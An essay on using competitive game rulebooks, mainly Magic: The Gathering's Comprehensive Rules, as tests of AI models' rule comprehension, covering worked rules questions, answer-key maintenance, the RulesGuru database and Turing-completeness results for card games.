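# Competitive game rulebooks as tests of how well AI models follow rules

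## Dense game rulebooks and the case for testing models on them

A dense rulebook is a long, numbered, heavily cross-referenced set of game rules meant to settle every dispute that can arise in competitive play. Most games don't need one, but trading card games do, because each card has its own small rule and players can combine thousands of cards in ways nobody has tried. The main example here is *Magic: The Gathering*, which the American company Wizards of the Coast has published since 1993. Yu-Gi-Oh!, some modern board games, role-playing games and professional sports have similar rulebooks, though they differ considerably in how strictly they are worded.

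AI models increasingly work under written rules, such as company policies and legal codes, but it is hard to measure how well a model follows a text when competent readers disagree about what the text requires. Competitive games have officials, published answers and software to settle such disagreements, so a question about a game's rules may have an answer that testers can check.

### What the rulebook consists of

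A Magic player plays cards from a deck onto a shared area called the battlefield. Some cards are lands, which a player can tap, or turn sideways to show that they are in use, to get mana. Mana is needed to play nearly everything else: creatures that attack, one-off spells, and enchantments that stay on the battlefield and change how the game works. The rules become difficult to apply when two cards change the same thing at once.

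The Comprehensive Rules cover such cases. According to MTG Wiki's *Comprehensive Rules*, the first attempt to formalise the game's rules came in 1995, and the text had grown to 292 pages by June 2024. MTG Wiki's *Portal:Rules* gives 299 pages for April 4, 2025, and later card sets have added more. The current edition belongs to the *Star Trek* card set of November 2026. Wizards of the Coast's *Rules* page offers the document as a reference for specific questions and does not expect players to read it through. Each topic has a three-digit number, with decimals and letters for its parts. For example, 613 covers the interaction of continuous effects, 613.8 covers one aspect of that interaction, and 613.8a gives a definition within it.

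The rules of *Magic: The Gathering* change with every set, as Magic Judges' *Why Unofficial Update Bulletins?* (2026) explains, and Wizards of the Coast published its summaries of the changes only sporadically between the autumn of 2023 and the end of 2025. Wizards' *Star Trek Update Bulletin*, dated November 6, 2026, lists new rules for three new mechanics, a clarification of rule 208.3 on power and toughness, and a new rule 508.4e, which Wizards wrote to support an ability on one card, Kira Nerys, Firebrand. Anyone who maintains an answer key has to recheck it against each new edition of the rules.

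The cards contain the rest of the rules. A card's current official wording is its Oracle text, which overrides the printed text. Players look it up in Gatherer, the official card database, or on unofficial sites such as Scryfall. Many cards also have rulings, which are short official notes on how the card behaves in a particular situation. Wizards of the Coast's *Magic Rules Blog* introduces the three-person team that maintains all this. One of them, Eliana Rabinowitz, learned to play by reading the Comprehensive Rules, which shows that it is at least possible to learn the game from the text.

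Tournament players can call a judge. MTG Wiki's *Judge* describes three levels of judge, from those who run events in shops to those who lead large events, and a right of appeal to a head judge, whose ruling is final. Judges may explain rules and supply Oracle text, but they may not give strategic advice. A researcher who wants certified judges to write or mark questions has had an unsettled profession to draw on. Wizards ended its partnership with the certifying body, Judge Academy, in October 2023, a volunteer successor faded, and Wizards did not hire someone to rebuild an official programme until October 2025.

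Yu-Gi-Oh! relies more on rulings, and some of them already resemble test items. Redshift (2026), in *[OCG] November 2026 Rulings Update*, collects new entries from the game's card database, each a question about a specific situation followed by its answer. (OCG is the version of the game sold in Asia.) Magic's nearest equivalent is the judge quiz. Magic Judges' *A Rules Quiz for Magic* (2026) has twenty multiple-choice questions on one new card set. Each question gives the Oracle text of every card involved and all relevant details of the game state, and the answers cite the numbered rules that justify them.

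### One question worked in full

Li (2018), in *effect “depend on” question*, asked a judges' forum whether an ordinary Island can produce black mana when it is on the battlefield with the enchantment Blood Moon and the land Urborg, Tomb of Yawgmoth.

Magic has five basic land types. Rule 305.6 gives lands of each type the ability to make one colour of mana: white for Plains, blue for Island, black for Swamp, red for Mountain and green for Forest. Somewhat confusingly, "basic" is also a separate label that a land either has or lacks. The ordinary Island has it, but Urborg doesn't, so Urborg would still be a nonbasic land if an effect turned it into a Mountain.

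Blood Moon's full text is "Nonbasic lands are Mountains." Scryfall's *Urborg, Tomb of Yawgmoth* gives Urborg's text as "Each land is a Swamp in addition to its other land types." Despite the similar wording, Blood Moon *sets* a type and Urborg *adds* one, and rule 305.7 treats these differently. A land whose type is set to a basic land type loses its old land types and the abilities in its text, and gains the new type's mana ability. A land that gains an additional type keeps everything it had. So applying Blood Moon to Urborg removes the ability that makes lands Swamps. If Urborg's effect applies before that removal, an Island also becomes a Swamp; otherwise, it stays as it was.

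Rule 613 sorts continuous effects (those that last for a period or for as long as a card stays in play) into seven layers, which players apply in this order: copying, control, text, type, colour, abilities, and power and toughness. Both effects here change types, so both belong to layer 4, and the layers alone do not determine which applies first.

Within a layer, rule 613.7 applies effects in timestamp order by default, oldest first. Judge Academy illustrates this with Darkest Hour, which makes all creatures black, and Moonlace, which makes one target colourless. If a player casts Moonlace on a creature after Darkest Hour arrives, the creature ends up colourless, but in the opposite order it ends up black. If timestamps alone decided the order, the answer for the Island would depend on which card arrived first.

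| Order of arrival | The Island by timestamps alone | The Island under the full rules |
|---|---|---|
| Urborg, then Blood Moon | Island and Swamp, makes blue or black | Island, makes blue only |
| Blood Moon, then Urborg | Island, makes blue only | Island, makes blue only |

The last column differs because of dependency, the exception in rule 613.8. Under 613.8a, effect A depends on effect B if three conditions hold. First, both apply in the same layer. Second, applying B would change A's text or existence, what A applies to, or what A does to those things. Third, either both effects come from a "characteristic-defining ability" (roughly, an ability that states what the card itself is) or neither does. Under 613.8b, a dependent effect applies just after the effect it depends on.

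The test has to be run in both directions. If Blood Moon applies first, Urborg loses its ability and its effect ends, so Urborg's effect depends on Blood Moon's. If Urborg applies first, every land also becomes a Swamp, but this doesn't change which lands are basic. Blood Moon still turns the same lands into Mountains, so its effect does not depend on Urborg's. If each effect had depended on the other, the rules would have used timestamps to order them. Blood Moon's effect therefore always applies first, Urborg becomes a Mountain that makes red mana, and nothing remains to turn the Island into a Swamp. The answer to Li's question is no, whichever card entered play first. Nathan Long, a judge, gave the same analysis on the forum, saying that both effects apply in layer 4 and that Urborg's depends on Blood Moon's.

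Players who know the layers can still get this wrong. In a players' thread, *If I play Urborg, Tomb of Yawgmoth after Blood Moon?* (2016), one participant argued that nonbasic lands would be both Mountains and Swamps, since type changes happen in layer 4 and the removal of abilities only in layer 6. That would be true of a card that simply removed abilities. But the player missed rule 305.7, in a different chapter, which makes the loss of abilities part of setting the land type, so with Blood Moon it happens in layer 4 as well. Another participant answered by quoting an official ruling from 2008 that all nonbasic lands would be Mountains and not Swamps.

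That ruling covered only nonbasic lands, so it left the effect on basic lands unclear. Waldman (2016), in *Urborg + Blood Moon*, understood what happened to Urborg but thought, after reading the rulings in Gatherer, that a basic Plains might also become a Swamp. Long answered that it did not. Under the broader 2021 ruling that Scryfall now shows, an Urborg that has lost its abilities in this way does not turn any lands into Swamps.

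Rule numbers also change. In 2018 Long cited the definition of dependency as 613.7a. In April 2020 Wizards inserted a new rule 613.2, which moved the later rules up by one number. The definition is now 613.8a, and 613.7 covers timestamps. The November 2026 bulletin lists no change to 305 or 613. A model that cites 613.7a today might be applying the right rule from an old source, and a strict marker would have to decide how much credit to give it.

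Wizards of the Coast's *Comprehensive Rules Changes* (2020) states that the layers are meant to make a player's best guess about two effects usually correct, while accepting a few "weirdos" such as Magus of the Moon, a creature with Blood Moon's effect. A tester who drew questions at random from ordinary games would thus mostly reward good guesses. The informative questions are those where the natural guess is wrong under the rules, and these are few and rather famous.

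### Four abilities that a test can confuse

"Knowing the rules" covers at least four abilities, and a score is hard to interpret until it is clear which of them produced it.

Recalling a rule is the simplest task. Reciting Magic's rule 613.8a shows little more than that the text was in the model's training data. A closed-book test, which Magic's judge organisations use for some certifications, tests recall even if the examiner doesn't intend it to. An open-book test removes most of the need for recall.

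Rule comprehension is the ability to work out what a rule requires in a given situation. It has two parts that can fail separately. Rule selection is finding the rules that bear on the case, and rule application is working out what they imply. The player who forgot rule 305.7 failed at selection. Someone who found all the right rules but checked for dependency in only one direction would have made an application error, even if the final answer happened to be correct. In a similar case from the 2026 quiz, a spell has turned an enchantment with levels into a creature, and an opponent removes counters from it. Its level stays the same, because rule 716.2b makes the level of this kind of enchantment only a designation. A player relying on memory could wrongly conclude that the level drops, because some older Magic creatures do keep their levels as counters.

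Rule adherence means acting as the rule requires, so it shows only in behaviour and a written quiz does not measure it. A model could correctly explain why the Island makes no black mana and then, forty moves into a game, try to use one to cast a black spell. Human players make this kind of mistake too. The official documents listed by Magic Judges (2024) include a guide to infractions and penalties, and presumably many of the offenders could have stated the rule they broke.

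Playing well is a separate skill from understanding the rules. Whether to cast Blood Moon depends on the opponent's deck, the cards in hand and the state of the game, and the Comprehensive Rules don't help with that decision. The ban on strategic advice from judges reflects the same distinction. A player can make only legal moves and still play hopelessly. A program that offers only legal moves also lets its user win games without understanding why those moves are legal. A win rate is therefore poor evidence of how well a player understands the rules.

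### The argument in five premises

The argument for testing models on dense rulebooks is mainly about whether they understand rules, with the further hope that understanding carries over to following them. It depends on five premises, some more important than others. Without the first, there would be nothing to grade a model's answer against. If the second were false, the test would still work but would be slow and expensive.

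1. The rules fix an answer. Given a full description of the situation, exactly one outcome is correct, and it follows from the rules and not from an official's discretion. Questions on which the official texts are silent or in conflict would count against this, and so would questions on which experienced judges, with the same texts open, went on disagreeing. A head judge's final word does not rescue the premise, since a ruling can be final and mistaken.

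2. Someone can obtain that answer cheaply and at scale. Twenty careful questions per card set is a good quiz and a small benchmark. Larger numbers would have to come from archives of rulings or from a rules engine, a program that holds the game state and works out the results of legal actions. The premise is in trouble if the archives contain many outdated answers, or if the engines go wrong on just those rare interactions that make the best questions.

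3. A correct answer shows comprehension and not memory. The Blood Moon question is a poor test in this respect. Long answered it on a public forum in 2018, an official ruling has covered it since 2021, and a model may simply repeat what they say. This problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A sharp fall in scores when testers rename the cards, invent new ones or alter a rule would suggest that the original scores owed a lot to memory.

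4. A tester can check the reasoning as well as the answer. Numbered rules make this look easy, because an explanation can cite its authority at each step. There are two separate things to check, however. One is whether the steps are valid. Magic Judges' *Blood Moon, Progenitor of Dependency* (2019) identifies the dependency between the two cards but places type-changing effects in layer 6 instead of layer 4, a slip that a marker who looked only at the outcome would never notice. The other is whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the stated steps reflect what actually produced the answer. A model that kept its answer after a tester had removed or reversed the rule it cited would be evidence against that, however tidy its citations were.

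5. The score says something about following other rules. Few people outside the game need to know what an Island does under Blood Moon. The test matters if a model that handles 305.7 and 613.8 also does better with a benefits code or an employer's instructions, where the terms are vaguer and nobody has written a dependency rule. If models' Magic scores failed to predict their performance on such texts, the premise would be false. It would also be of little use if the scores predicted that performance only as well as any general test of ability does, because then the rulebook would have added nothing.

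## When a rulebook settles the answer

The rules fixed one answer for the Island under Blood Moon, as the first premise requires, and they seem to do the same for most tournament rules questions. But that answer depended on agreement about which official texts count and which takes precedence when they conflict. The texts also contain mistakes, and a revision can make a previously correct answer wrong.

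### Which text prevails

Magic has a fairly clear order of authority, set partly by the Comprehensive Rules and partly by Wizards of the Coast's *Magic: The Gathering Tournament Rules* (2025), which govern organised events.

| Texts in conflict | Which prevails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A card's text and a general rule | The card's text | Rule 101.1 |
| An effect that allows something and one that forbids it | The one that forbids it | Rule 101.2 |
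| The printed card and its Oracle text | The Oracle text | Rule 108.1 |
| The Comprehensive Rules and the Tournament Rules | The Tournament Rules | Tournament Rules, introduction |
| The Tournament Rules and an event's official fact sheet | The fact sheet | Tournament Rules, introduction |

A card overrides only the rule it contradicts. For example, players may normally play one land per turn. The enchantment Exploration lets its controller play a second, but still only when the rules allow land plays.

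Rulings and release notes fit less neatly into this order. Release notes are explanatory articles Wizards publishes with each card set, and many of the rulings in Gatherer repeat them. Both apply the rules to examples and can't themselves change a rule or a card. Wizards Play Network (2015), Wizards' programme for game shops, described Gatherer as "a kind of FAQ for every card ever printed", which is about right. If a ruling conflicts with a rule, somebody at Wizards has made a mistake, but the order of authority doesn't show whether it is in the ruling or the rule.

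A head judge can settle the dispute for one event only, and may overrule Oracle text that contains an error. At prerelease events, where people play with a new set before its official release, judges may also apply rules they expect Wizards to add, according to the annotated Tournament Rules from Magic Judges. Two judges could therefore give different answers on the same weekend without breaking policy.

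### Yu-Gi-Oh! and answers outside the card text

Konami, which publishes Yu-Gi-Oh!, relies on a short rulebook, conventions of wording and many rulings on individual cards. Some of the conventions can be learned. An optional effect that begins "When this happens: You can" is lost if something else happens before the player can use it, whereas one that begins "If this happens: You can" is not. Peten the Dark Clown has a "when" effect that its owner may use when the card goes to the discard pile. A player who gives up Peten to summon a bigger monster can't use the effect, because the summoning happens after Peten is discarded. The card doesn't explain this, but someone who knows the convention can work it out.

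Other answers are harder to derive. Konami's Japanese card database adds notes to many cards that classify each effect and record whether it targets and whether a player may use it in the Damage Step, a part of combat when most effects can't be used. The card text often doesn't settle these points. For some situations Konami's official answer has been *chōsei-chū*, roughly "still being worked out", and in those cases an answer key can't list a correct answer.

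A Yu-Gi-Oh! test would therefore measure something slightly different from what the five premises describe. A model given only the card and the rulebook may be unable to reach the official answer, however well it reasons. Testers could also supply the relevant rulings, but the model would then have to find a precedent and extend it to a new case, which is closer to how lawyers use earlier judgments. That skill might well be worth testing too.

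### How an answer key goes wrong

The simplest way for an answer key to become wrong is for the rulebook's edition to change. Blood Moon's effect on a land called Urza's Saga is an example. A Saga works through numbered chapters, one per turn, and its controller sacrifices it after the last. Blood Moon turns Urza's Saga into a Mountain and removes its chapters. Under the older rules, a Saga without chapters had a final chapter number of zero, so it counted as finished and its controller had to sacrifice it almost immediately. Magic Judges' *An Unofficial Magic: The Gathering—FINAL FANTASY Update Bulletin* (2025) explains that Wizards then exempted Sagas without chapter abilities from that rule, so Urza's Saga now stays on the battlefield and makes red mana. An answer key from before the change would still put the land in the graveyard, and a tester who checked only for new wording on the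 two cards would miss the error.

That case is fairly unusual, but the rules for ordinary combat have changed too. According to MTG Wiki's list of rules changes, the *Foundations* set, released in November 2024, abolished "damage assignment order". Suppose a creature that deals 4 damage attacks and is blocked by two creatures that each take 3 damage to kill. Under the old rules, the attacking player put the blockers in order and had to assign enough damage to kill the first before assigning any to the second. Once the order was set, the defending player could cast a spell giving the first blocker 3 more toughness, and both blockers would survive. Under the current rules, the attacking player sees the spell before choosing how to divide the damage, and can assign 3 to the other blocker and kill it. The recorded answer to any old quiz question that relies on this trick is therefore now wrong.

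Card wording changes as well. When the creature Tragic Banshee arrives, an opposing creature gets -1/-1 (one less power and one less toughness) until the end of the turn, or -13/-13 if a creature has died that turn. Magic Judges point out in *An Unofficial Update Bulletin for Aetherdrift* (2025) that the printed text set no time limit on the -13/-13. A 15/15 creature would have stayed a 2/2 indefinitely. Since early 2025 the Oracle text has limited the larger penalty to the same turn, so the creature recovers. Wizards did not change Festering Newt, an older card with the same construction, so a model that treats the two cards alike will get one of them wrong.

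The same update reworded more than 13,000 cards, almost all without changing what they do. Wizards had decided that most cards should refer to themselves as "this creature" or "this card" instead of by name. A program that compared old and new card text would have flagged every reworded card, and a tester would have had to find Tragic Banshee among them.

Gaps in the rules are more troubling for the first premise, because there the current texts fail to support the accepted answer. The *Lost Caverns of Ixalan* set introduced a land type called Cave in November 2023. According to MTG Wiki, Wizards did not add Cave to the Comprehensive Rules' list of all land types until the *Murders at Karlov Manor* set the following February. In the meantime, a very literal reader could have argued that a Cave under Blood Moon remained a Cave, since rule 305.7 removes a land's old *land types* and Cave was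 not on the list, though no sensible judge would have accepted this. Wizards took fifteen months to add Quintorius, a subtype from the same set, to the rules.

Magic Judges found two gaps with stranger consequences. Some creatures in Magic are Mounts, and a player "saddles" one by tapping other creatures whose total power reaches a given number. The definition of saddling lacked the word "total", so read literally, it stopped creatures from combining their power as intended. The other gap concerns "max speed", a condition that switches on an extra ability once a player's speed reaches 4. Leonin Surveyor has such an ability, meant for use from the graveyard. But the rule in the *Aetherdrift* edition switched it on only while the card was on the battlefield, where it was useless. According to the rulebook's glossary and the rulings in Gatherer, the ability worked in the graveyard.

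So the official texts do sometimes conflict, which the first premise can't tolerate if "the rules" means the literal text. It does better if "the rules" includes what Wizards evidently meant, since experienced judges would have agreed about Caves, Mounts and Leonin Surveyor. The difference matters in a test of AI models, because a model that applied the defective text perfectly would lose the mark. A tester should drop such questions, or else state in the question which reading to use. (Magic also allows positions whose outcome no procedure can work out, which is a separate difficulty.)

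An under-described situation may not have a single answer even when the rules are clear. The Magic Judges quiz on the 2025 *Spider-Man* set guards against this with a page of conventions. Players have whatever mana and cards they need for the actions described, anything the question does not mention is absent or irrelevant, and every action is legal unless one of the possible answers claims otherwise. Yet in one question the player draws one card or three, depending on how they divide an attacking creature's damage, and the correct option is "One or three, depending on Arnold's choices." An answer key that listed only "three" would mark this more careful answer wrong. In another question, the result depends on the order in which a player arranged some abilities. The rules determine the result of each choice but not which choice the player makes.

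A rule change can settle a question whose answer used to depend on a player's choice. When the spell Abuelo's Awakening returned the god Heliod to the battlefield as a creature, Heliod's controller used to choose whether the spell's effect or Heliod's own "isn't a creature" effect applied last. Since the *Edge of Eternities* set, according to MTG Wiki, the spell's effect always applies last, so Heliod is always a creature.

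Finally, an answer key can be wrong. The published explanation for the same quiz question about drawing cards contains a small error. The attacking creature deals 6 damage and has trample, which lets its controller assign any damage beyond what would kill the blocker to the defending player. According to the explanation, 2 damage must go to the blocker, which leaves up to 4 for the player. But the blocker's toughness in the question is 3, so 3 damage must go to the blocker and up to 3 can go to the player. The final answer of one or three cards is still correct, because some damage can get through either way. But someone who marked a model's reasoning against the explanation would penalise it for correct arithmetic.

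The largest documented failure was in Gatherer. In 2025 Wizards launched a new version of the database that damaged the official text of many cards. One ability of the card Realmbreaker costs ten mana, which Magic writes as a single symbol containing the number 10. The new Gatherer split it into a 1 and a 0, which add up to one. Several hundred cards lost all their rules text. Magic Judges catalogued the damage in a satirical article that pretends Wizards intended all of it and urges judges to follow the new text to the letter. Magic Judges' *An Unofficial Late October 2025 Gatherer Update Bulletin* (2025) reports that an unscheduled update in the last week of October reversed most of the cost changes but left two cards uncorrected. A program that built its key from Gatherer during those months would have got Realmbreaker's cost wrong even though it followed the order of authority correctly.

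The new Gatherer also began to show different rulings for different printings of the same card. The older printings of the spell Mizzix's Mastery have rulings about copies that the player doesn't cast, but the *Final Fantasy* printing has none. A tester who looked up only the newest printing could conclude that Wizards had never addressed the point.

### RulesGuru

RulesGuru, a free database that judges use for study and teaching, is the nearest thing to a large, maintained answer key for Magic. King (2018) announced it to other judges in *Introducing a new website for rules questions*, saying its questions ranged from the simplest keywords to "the hardest corner cases". Anyone can submit a question, and a reviewer checks it for accuracy before it goes on the site. Answers quote the supporting rules. The live database has around 7,000 rows, according to the project's code page, KingSupernova31's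 *RulesGuru*. Some rows may not be finished questions, so the number of usable ones may be lower.

Volunteers do most of the work on RulesGuru. Its maintenance team seeks rules experts to write and vet questions, and also keeps existing questions up to date (Magic Judges, *RulesGuru*). Since 2020 the site has also been able to show contributors' names (King, 2020, *RulesGuru recognitions and other updates*), which makes it a little easier to trace a doubtful question to its writer.

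In February 2019 King added templates, which let the writer of a question specify a kind of card instead of a particular one. Each time the site displays the question, it picks from a list of all matching cards. It adds cards from new sets to the list automatically. Templates are attractive for testing AI models because one reviewed question can yield hundreds of variants, and a model can't have seen all of them discussed on a forum.

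A reviewer may approve a template without seeing every variant and so miss an error. For example, a template might ask what happens to a nonbasic land when Blood Moon arrives and answer that it stays on the battlefield as a Mountain. Until 2025 that was true of almost every nonbasic land but false of Urza's Saga. To catch the exception, the template's author would have had to think of it, or someone would have had to check the whole list. Changes in card wording can also break a template's search for matching cards. In 2024 Wizards shortened "enters the battlefield" to "enters" on most cards, and a template that searched for the longer phrase would have stopped finding them.

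KingSupernova31 evidently has this sort of problem in mind. Under the guidelines for programmers, the site should automatically check imported card data for changes and email the owner when something falls outside the expected range. This protects well against a new card layout, but it would not catch a change like the one to Sagas, where the card data stayed valid but the answer changed because of a rule. The licence forbids using the code for AI training, so anyone who wants to build a benchmark on RulesGuru should ask its owner first.

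### Rules that leave room for discretion

Magic judges have little discretion over how cards work, but they have some over penalties. Magic Judges' *The One About Card Names* (2024) describes rules questions as usually black and white, but gives an example of a penalty on which experienced judges might strongly disagree. Players at many events hand in a list of the cards in their decks, and a player who lists the wrong card loses a game. The head judge may waive this penalty if the entry is inaccurate but obvious. If a player writes "K Command", a judge who follows the player's style of play will know that this means Kolaghan's Command and do nothing. A judge who doesn't might wonder whether it means Kayla's Command or Krenko's Command, and would be right to impose the loss. Both judges would be following the policy. Wizards could have required full card names, but accepted some inconsistency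 to avoid punishing clerical errors.

Players can also agree to set a rule aside. When Wizards of the Coast added a rule in 2020 about bringing outside cards into Commander, a popular casual format, its rules manager told groups they could ignore it if everyone wanted to.

Role-playing games leave much more to judgment. In Dungeons & Dragons, one participant runs the game and may interpret, bend or replace the rules for the sake of the story. Semafor reported in January 2026 that researchers had used the game to test language models. A tester can still check whether an attack hits a monster, because that depends on arithmetic. But whether a character can talk a guard into opening a gate depends largely on what the person running the game finds plausible, so an answer key for that question would reflect one person's taste.

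Professional sports rulebooks contain both rules that depend on measurement and rules that depend on judgement. In association football, a player can be in an offside position only if they are in the opponents' half and nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, which can be measured. A careless tackle earns only a free kick, a reckless one a yellow card, and one made with excessive force a red card. The Laws of the Game define all three terms, but a referee still has to judge how much regard a player showed for an opponent's safety, and two good referees can reach different decisions about the same tackle. A tester could ask a panel of referees and check whether a model's decision falls within the range they give. This is a reasonable way to measure judgement, but the rulebook no longer supplies the answer, and each question costs more.

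### What an answer key needs

Every item should include the date of the rules edition it relies on and a saved copy of each card's Oracle text. The printed card is also worth keeping to check the database against. For example, a person should review any card whose cost is ten in print but one in the database.

The question has to give the full game state, including the choices the players have already made, or ask for all possible outcomes. Conventions like those in the *Spider-Man* quiz keep the description short, provided that the model is given them too. Testers who show a picture instead, as Peper, Gandra and colleagues do with tabletop games in their benchmark LudoBench, need to make sure it contains everything that matters. It also helps to make guessing difficult, which is why Wiese (2017), in *Judge Booth*, asked fellow judges not to write yes/no questions. PoroTrainer, a site modelled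 on RulesGuru for a newer card game, has writers leave the players' names blank on its *Submit a question* page and fills in new ones each time, so that nobody recognises a question by the names.

The answer should both cite and quote its rules, because rule numbers can change. Citations help with maintaining the test as well as marking it. If every item about Sagas cites rule 714.4, a tester can find all of them when Wizards amends that rule. This works only if the writer cited every rule the answer depends on, including those that seemed unlikely to change.

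A second judge should then work out the answer from the same texts without seeing the proposed answer. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation first can easily accept a 2 that should have been a 3. If the two judges disagree and can't resolve it by pointing to a rule, the item probably doesn't belong in the test. The rate of such disagreements is worth publishing because it sets a rough limit on how much a model's score can mean.

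Some errors will still get through, so people need a way to dispute an item and the tester needs a way to withdraw it. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a judge should recheck the key, but should decide from the rules because models can share a mistake. After withdrawing an item, the tester should recalculate earlier scores without it. Otherwise a newer model may appear to have improved at Magic only because someone corrected an item involving Realmbreaker.

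## Questions about a game that no procedure can decide

A careful judge with the right texts may never be able to work out the answer to one kind of question about Magic, although the checks on an answer key assume that every answer can eventually be found. Players can reach positions in which neither has any decisions left and the rules determine everything that happens next, yet no general method can tell who will win. Such a position still has exactly one correct outcome, so the first premise holds, but the second may not, because nobody may be able to find out what that outcome is.

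### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a small number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state, or an instruction to halt. Given enough tape and time, a Turing machine can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, and a system is Turing complete if someone can build one inside it.

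The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt or run for ever. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if the procedure predicts a halt and halting if it doesn't. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist. Running a program isn't enough to find out, because one that is still going after a billion steps might halt on the next. Problems that no procedure can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable.

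### A computer made of Magic cards

*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes how to build a universal Turing machine within a two-player game. The construction uses a small machine by Yurii Rogozhin that has two states and eighteen symbols. All the cards fit in a 60-card deck that was legal in Legacy, a tournament format. A player with an extremely lucky draw could assemble the machine on the first turn.

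The tape consists of creature tokens, which are created by card effects and aren't cards themselves. A token's creature type represents the symbol in its cell, from Aetherborn for symbol 1 and Basilisk for symbol 2 up to Sliver for symbol 18. Its size gives its distance from the head. The token under the head is a 2/2 (power 2, toughness 2), its neighbours are 3/3 and the next ones out are 4/4. Green tokens are to the left of the head and white ones to the right.

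Triggered abilities, which happen automatically whenever a particular event occurs, serve as the machine's table of instructions. The creature Rotlung Reanimator normally makes a black Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Other cards let Alice permanently replace the colour and creature types in its text, so she makes many copies and edits each one differently. One copy makes a white 2/2 Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which encodes the instruction "if the symbol is 1, write 18 and move left".

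To read a cell, Alice casts Infest, which gives all creatures -2/-2 for the turn and so kills the 2/2 under the head. The matching Reanimator creates a replacement. Alice then casts Cleansing Beam, which would deal 2 damage to every creature of the new token's colour, except that a card called Vigor turns the damage into two +1/+1 counters on each. Finally, Soul Snuffers puts a -1/-1 counter on every creature. In this example the head starts on an Aetherborn, with an Elf to its left and a Basilisk to its right. (The sizes leave out Infest's temporary effect on the survivors.)

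| Stage | Elf (green) | Aetherborn | Sliver (white) | Basilisk (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/3 | 2/2 | – | 3/3 |
| After Infest | 3/3 | dead | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| After Cleansing Beam | 3/3 | – | 4/4 | 5/5 |
| After Soul Snuffers | 2/2 | – | 3/3 | 4/4 |

The Elf is now the 2/2, so the head has moved one cell to the left.

Each of the machine's two states has its own set of Reanimators. Only one set is active at a time, and the sets swap whenever the opponent, Bob, begins a turn. A step normally takes four turns for each player, so the same set is active for the next reading. An instruction to change state shortens the step to three turns, so the other set is active instead. If the machine reaches its halting instruction, a blue creature appears. Alice then has a creature of every colour and wins with the card Coalition Victory. If the machine never halts, the game never ends, which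 Churchill and colleagues treat as a draw under rule 104.4b of the 2018 rules.

Neither player can interfere except by conceding. One enchantment forces Alice to cast the only card in hand at the start of each turn, and another returns that card to the bottom of the deck, so Alice keeps casting the same few spells in the same order. Alice's one land stays tapped, nobody can attack, and Bob has no cards and never draws any. Cleansing Beam has only one legal target. An earlier four-player version by Churchill relied on abilities that players "may" use, so anyone could stop the machine by declining to use them. With those choices removed, the difficulty comes entirely from working out the consequences of the rules, not from strategy.

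No procedure can determine who wins from every position in which all remaining moves are forced. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, because anyone could translate a program into a row of tokens and ask whether Alice wins. *Optimizing for aggressive-style strategies in Flesh and Blood is NP-hard* (2025) notes that particular instances of an undecidable problem can still be easy. For example, if the program halts after three steps, anyone can find the winner by following those steps.

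*A Programming Language Embedded in Magic* (Howe and Churchill, 2024) describes a programmable computer built from Magic cards and a program for it that tests the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Bob wins if the program finds a sequence that gets stuck in a cycle that doesn't include 1, and otherwise the game is a draw. Nobody knew in 2024 which would happen, so a judge could explain every action in the game without being able to say how it would end.

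The individual actions raise ordinary rules questions, and one of them involves rule 305.7, which decided the Blood Moon case. Howe and Churchill use an effect that turns Islands into Islands, which removes any other land types they have.

### Harder questions and other games

*Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (Biderman, 2020) gives the players back some decisions. Over n turns they choose whole numbers. The machine then takes those numbers as input and searches for a solution to an equation that contains them, and Alice wins if it finds one. Whether Alice can force a win therefore depends on whether a statement such as "there is an a such that, for every b, there is a c…" is true. With enough turns, Biderman can encode any statement of ordinary arithmetic in this way, so a procedure that could always determine whether a winning strategy exists could also determine whether any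 such statement is true, which even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem couldn't do.

The proof requires players to write numbers in binary. It treats a game as strategically over once no decisions remain, even though the machine may still run for a long time. It does not settle how to check that a move is legal.

Yu-Gi-Oh! seems to have fewer effects that run without a player's choice. Nicolosi, Pisciotta and Bresolin (2026) therefore ask, in *Deciding Winning Strategies in Yu-Gi-Oh! TCG is Hard*, whether a given strategy wins from a given position whatever the opponent does. In their construction, one player stores a number as counters on a card and changes it by repeating loops that use other cards. The number encodes a Turing machine's tape, head position and state, and the strategy supplies the machine's program. If the computation halts, the player attacks and wins.

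They prove that the question is undecidable. With a second deck that lets the opponent keep choosing numbers, they also prove that it is Π¹₁-complete, and so harder than any problem that a single formula of arithmetic can express. They assume that players take finitely many actions per turn, that the match has no time limit, and that a program can always compute the position after a legal move.

Riftbound, a trading card game developed by Riot Games, first went on sale in 2025. In *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, Dalaklis and Fields (2026) show that no procedure can always determine whether a strategy will win within a single turn. Their player draws the whole deck, sets up a loop that yields unlimited resources, and then builds and runs a computing machine on the sixth turn. The opponent has to score points on a convenient schedule and otherwise do nothing, and the player concedes if the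 opponent interferes. Dalaklis and Fields accept that this makes their result weaker than the one for Magic.

They require a strategy to depend only on the state of the game, a restriction the Yu-Gi-Oh! paper lacks. Without it, a player could decide to run some unrelated program and concede if it halts, and predicting the result would be undecidable for reasons that have nothing to do with the cards. Nicolosi and colleagues allow any strategy a computer can follow, so their basic undecidability result may come as much from the strategies as from Yu-Gi-Oh!.

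A game can be Turing complete without a dense rulebook. *Turing Completeness of Greedy UNO with an Ultimately Periodic Infinite Deck* (Kuptsov and Khaziev, 2026) proves the same kind of result for UNO, a family game about matching colours and numbers. If the draw pile is endless and in a repeating order, and two players always play a card when they can, whether the game ends is undecidable. If players may draw even when they could play, a program can decide whether some sequence of legal moves ends the game. Turing completeness is therefore a weak reason to choose Magic as a test of rule comprehension.

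### One action, its legality and the whole game

The outcome of a whole game is a separate question from what a single action does and whether a player may take it.

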